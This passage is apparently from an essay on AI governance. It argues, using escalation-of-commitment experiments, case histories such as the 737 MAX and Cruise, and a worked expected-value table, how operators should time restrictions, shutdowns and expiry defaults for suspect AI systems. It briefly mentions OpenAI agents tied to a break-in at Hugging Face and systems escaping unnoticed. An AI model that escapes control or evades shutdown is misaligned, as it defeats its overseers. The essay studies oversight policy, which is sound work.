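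The two experiments suggest that people start projects too early and abandon them too late. Lifting a restriction is like starting a project, because it commits the operator to renewed exposure, and a shutdown is like abandoning one. If the results apply here, operators will tend to reopen suspect systems too soon and shut them down too late. They may not apply well, since both experiments gave individuals decisions with small stakes, whereas a company decides about a suspect system through committees, with lawyers and investors watching.

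Personal responsibility makes stopping harder. In Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), 240 business students played executives who divided research money between parts of a company. Those who learned that their own earlier choice was failing gave it about $13 million of the next $20 million, compared with about $9 million when somebody else had made the failing choice.

### What case histories leave out

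The first steps against OpenAI's agents, the 737 MAX and Cruise have a similar history:

| Case | First measure | What happened next | Days until a stronger measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents, July 2026 | Repairs to the server | Break-in at Hugging Face | 14 |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–19 | Instructions to pilots | Second crash | 126 |
| Cruise, 2023 | Half the fleet | Pedestrian dragged | 67 |

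In each case somebody did escalate, but only after the harm that an earlier escalation could have prevented. We can't conclude from these cases that restrictions usually fail in this way. People investigated them in detail because they went badly, and there is rarely a congressional report when a regulator limits a product and the fault turns out to be harmless.

Suppose regulators and companies impose 100 restrictions, of which 90 work and 10 end in serious harm. If the public hears of 5 per cent of the successes and 90 per cent of the failures, it will hear of 4 or 5 successes and 9 failures. Restriction will seem to fail about two-thirds of the time, when it fails one time in ten.

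Companies can distort the record in the other direction. OpenAI chose to publish its account of the long-horizon model, in which a pause worked, and no outsider knows how many other pauses went unreported. A system that escaped without anyone noticing would also count as a success. The cases therefore show how escalation can come too late, but they don't provide a probability to compare with the 19 per cent in the worked example. Estimating that probability would require a register of every restriction, recorded from the day it began, including those that ended quietly.

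### Triggers, outsiders and expiry dates

Some evidence supports fixing the criteria in advance. In *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (1997), Boulding, Morgan and Staelin gave managers a failing new product and tested several ways of helping them drop it. Better information did little. Two methods worked: committing the managers beforehand to a stopping rule, and bringing in a new person to make the decision. The experimenters could hold managers to the rule, but OpenAI and Anthropic were free to revise theirs.

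The benefit of a new decision-maker also appears outside the laboratory. In *Escalation at the Credit Window*, Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997) followed 132 Californian banks over nine years and found that banks that replaced senior managers were afterwards more likely to recognise and write off bad loans. New managers have no need to defend the old loans, though they may also write off too much so that later results look better. An AI developer could get some of the same benefit by giving the decision on a suspect system to people who did not build or release it.

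Giving the decision to an outside body does not guarantee that a shutdown will follow a restriction, as the 737 MAX shows. The FAA was not selling the aircraft, but it had certified it and so had its own earlier decision to defend. California's regulator had also allowed Cruise onto the roads, but it suspended Cruise's permits little more than two months after the first restriction. Outsiders also need their own evidence. METR and Redwood could describe weaknesses at OpenAI, but they could not confirm the repairs or delay the restart.

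An expiry date forces somebody to decide. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 set end dates for many of its new surveillance powers. Congress later made most of them permanent and repeatedly renewed others, so the dates often changed nothing. But because one power was due to expire in 2015, Congress stopped the bulk collection of Americans' phone records, and that power lapsed in 2020 when the House and Senate failed to agree on a renewal.

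Without an expiry date, whoever wants to stop has to make the case for stopping. In 2011 the US Food and Drug Administration gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug meant to reduce the risk of premature birth, on condition that a further trial confirmed the benefit. In 2019 the trial found no benefit. The manufacturer contested the withdrawal, and the drug stayed on the market until April 2023.

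For a restricted AI system, the important choice is what happens if the date passes and nobody acts. The restriction could lapse, which returns the system to full operation, or the permission to run could lapse, which shuts it down. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that nobody acts at the review date, whatever the evidence, and that the signal is otherwise perfect. Restriction then has these values in the worked example:

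| Loss if control is lost | If inaction returns the system to full operation | If inaction shuts it down for good |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63 | 67 |
| 10,000 | −131 | 49 |

The default hardly matters with the smaller loss, but with the larger one it determines whether the restriction was worth imposing. The real difference between the defaults is probably greater, because inaction is less likely when a harmless system is about to be shut down than when a dangerous one is about to return to full operation. The harmless system's customers and developer will press for a decision, while there may be nobody with a similar interest in stopping the dangerous one. That pressure can also make renewals routine, so a shutdown by default helps only if renewal requires new evidence that someone other than the developer has to accept.
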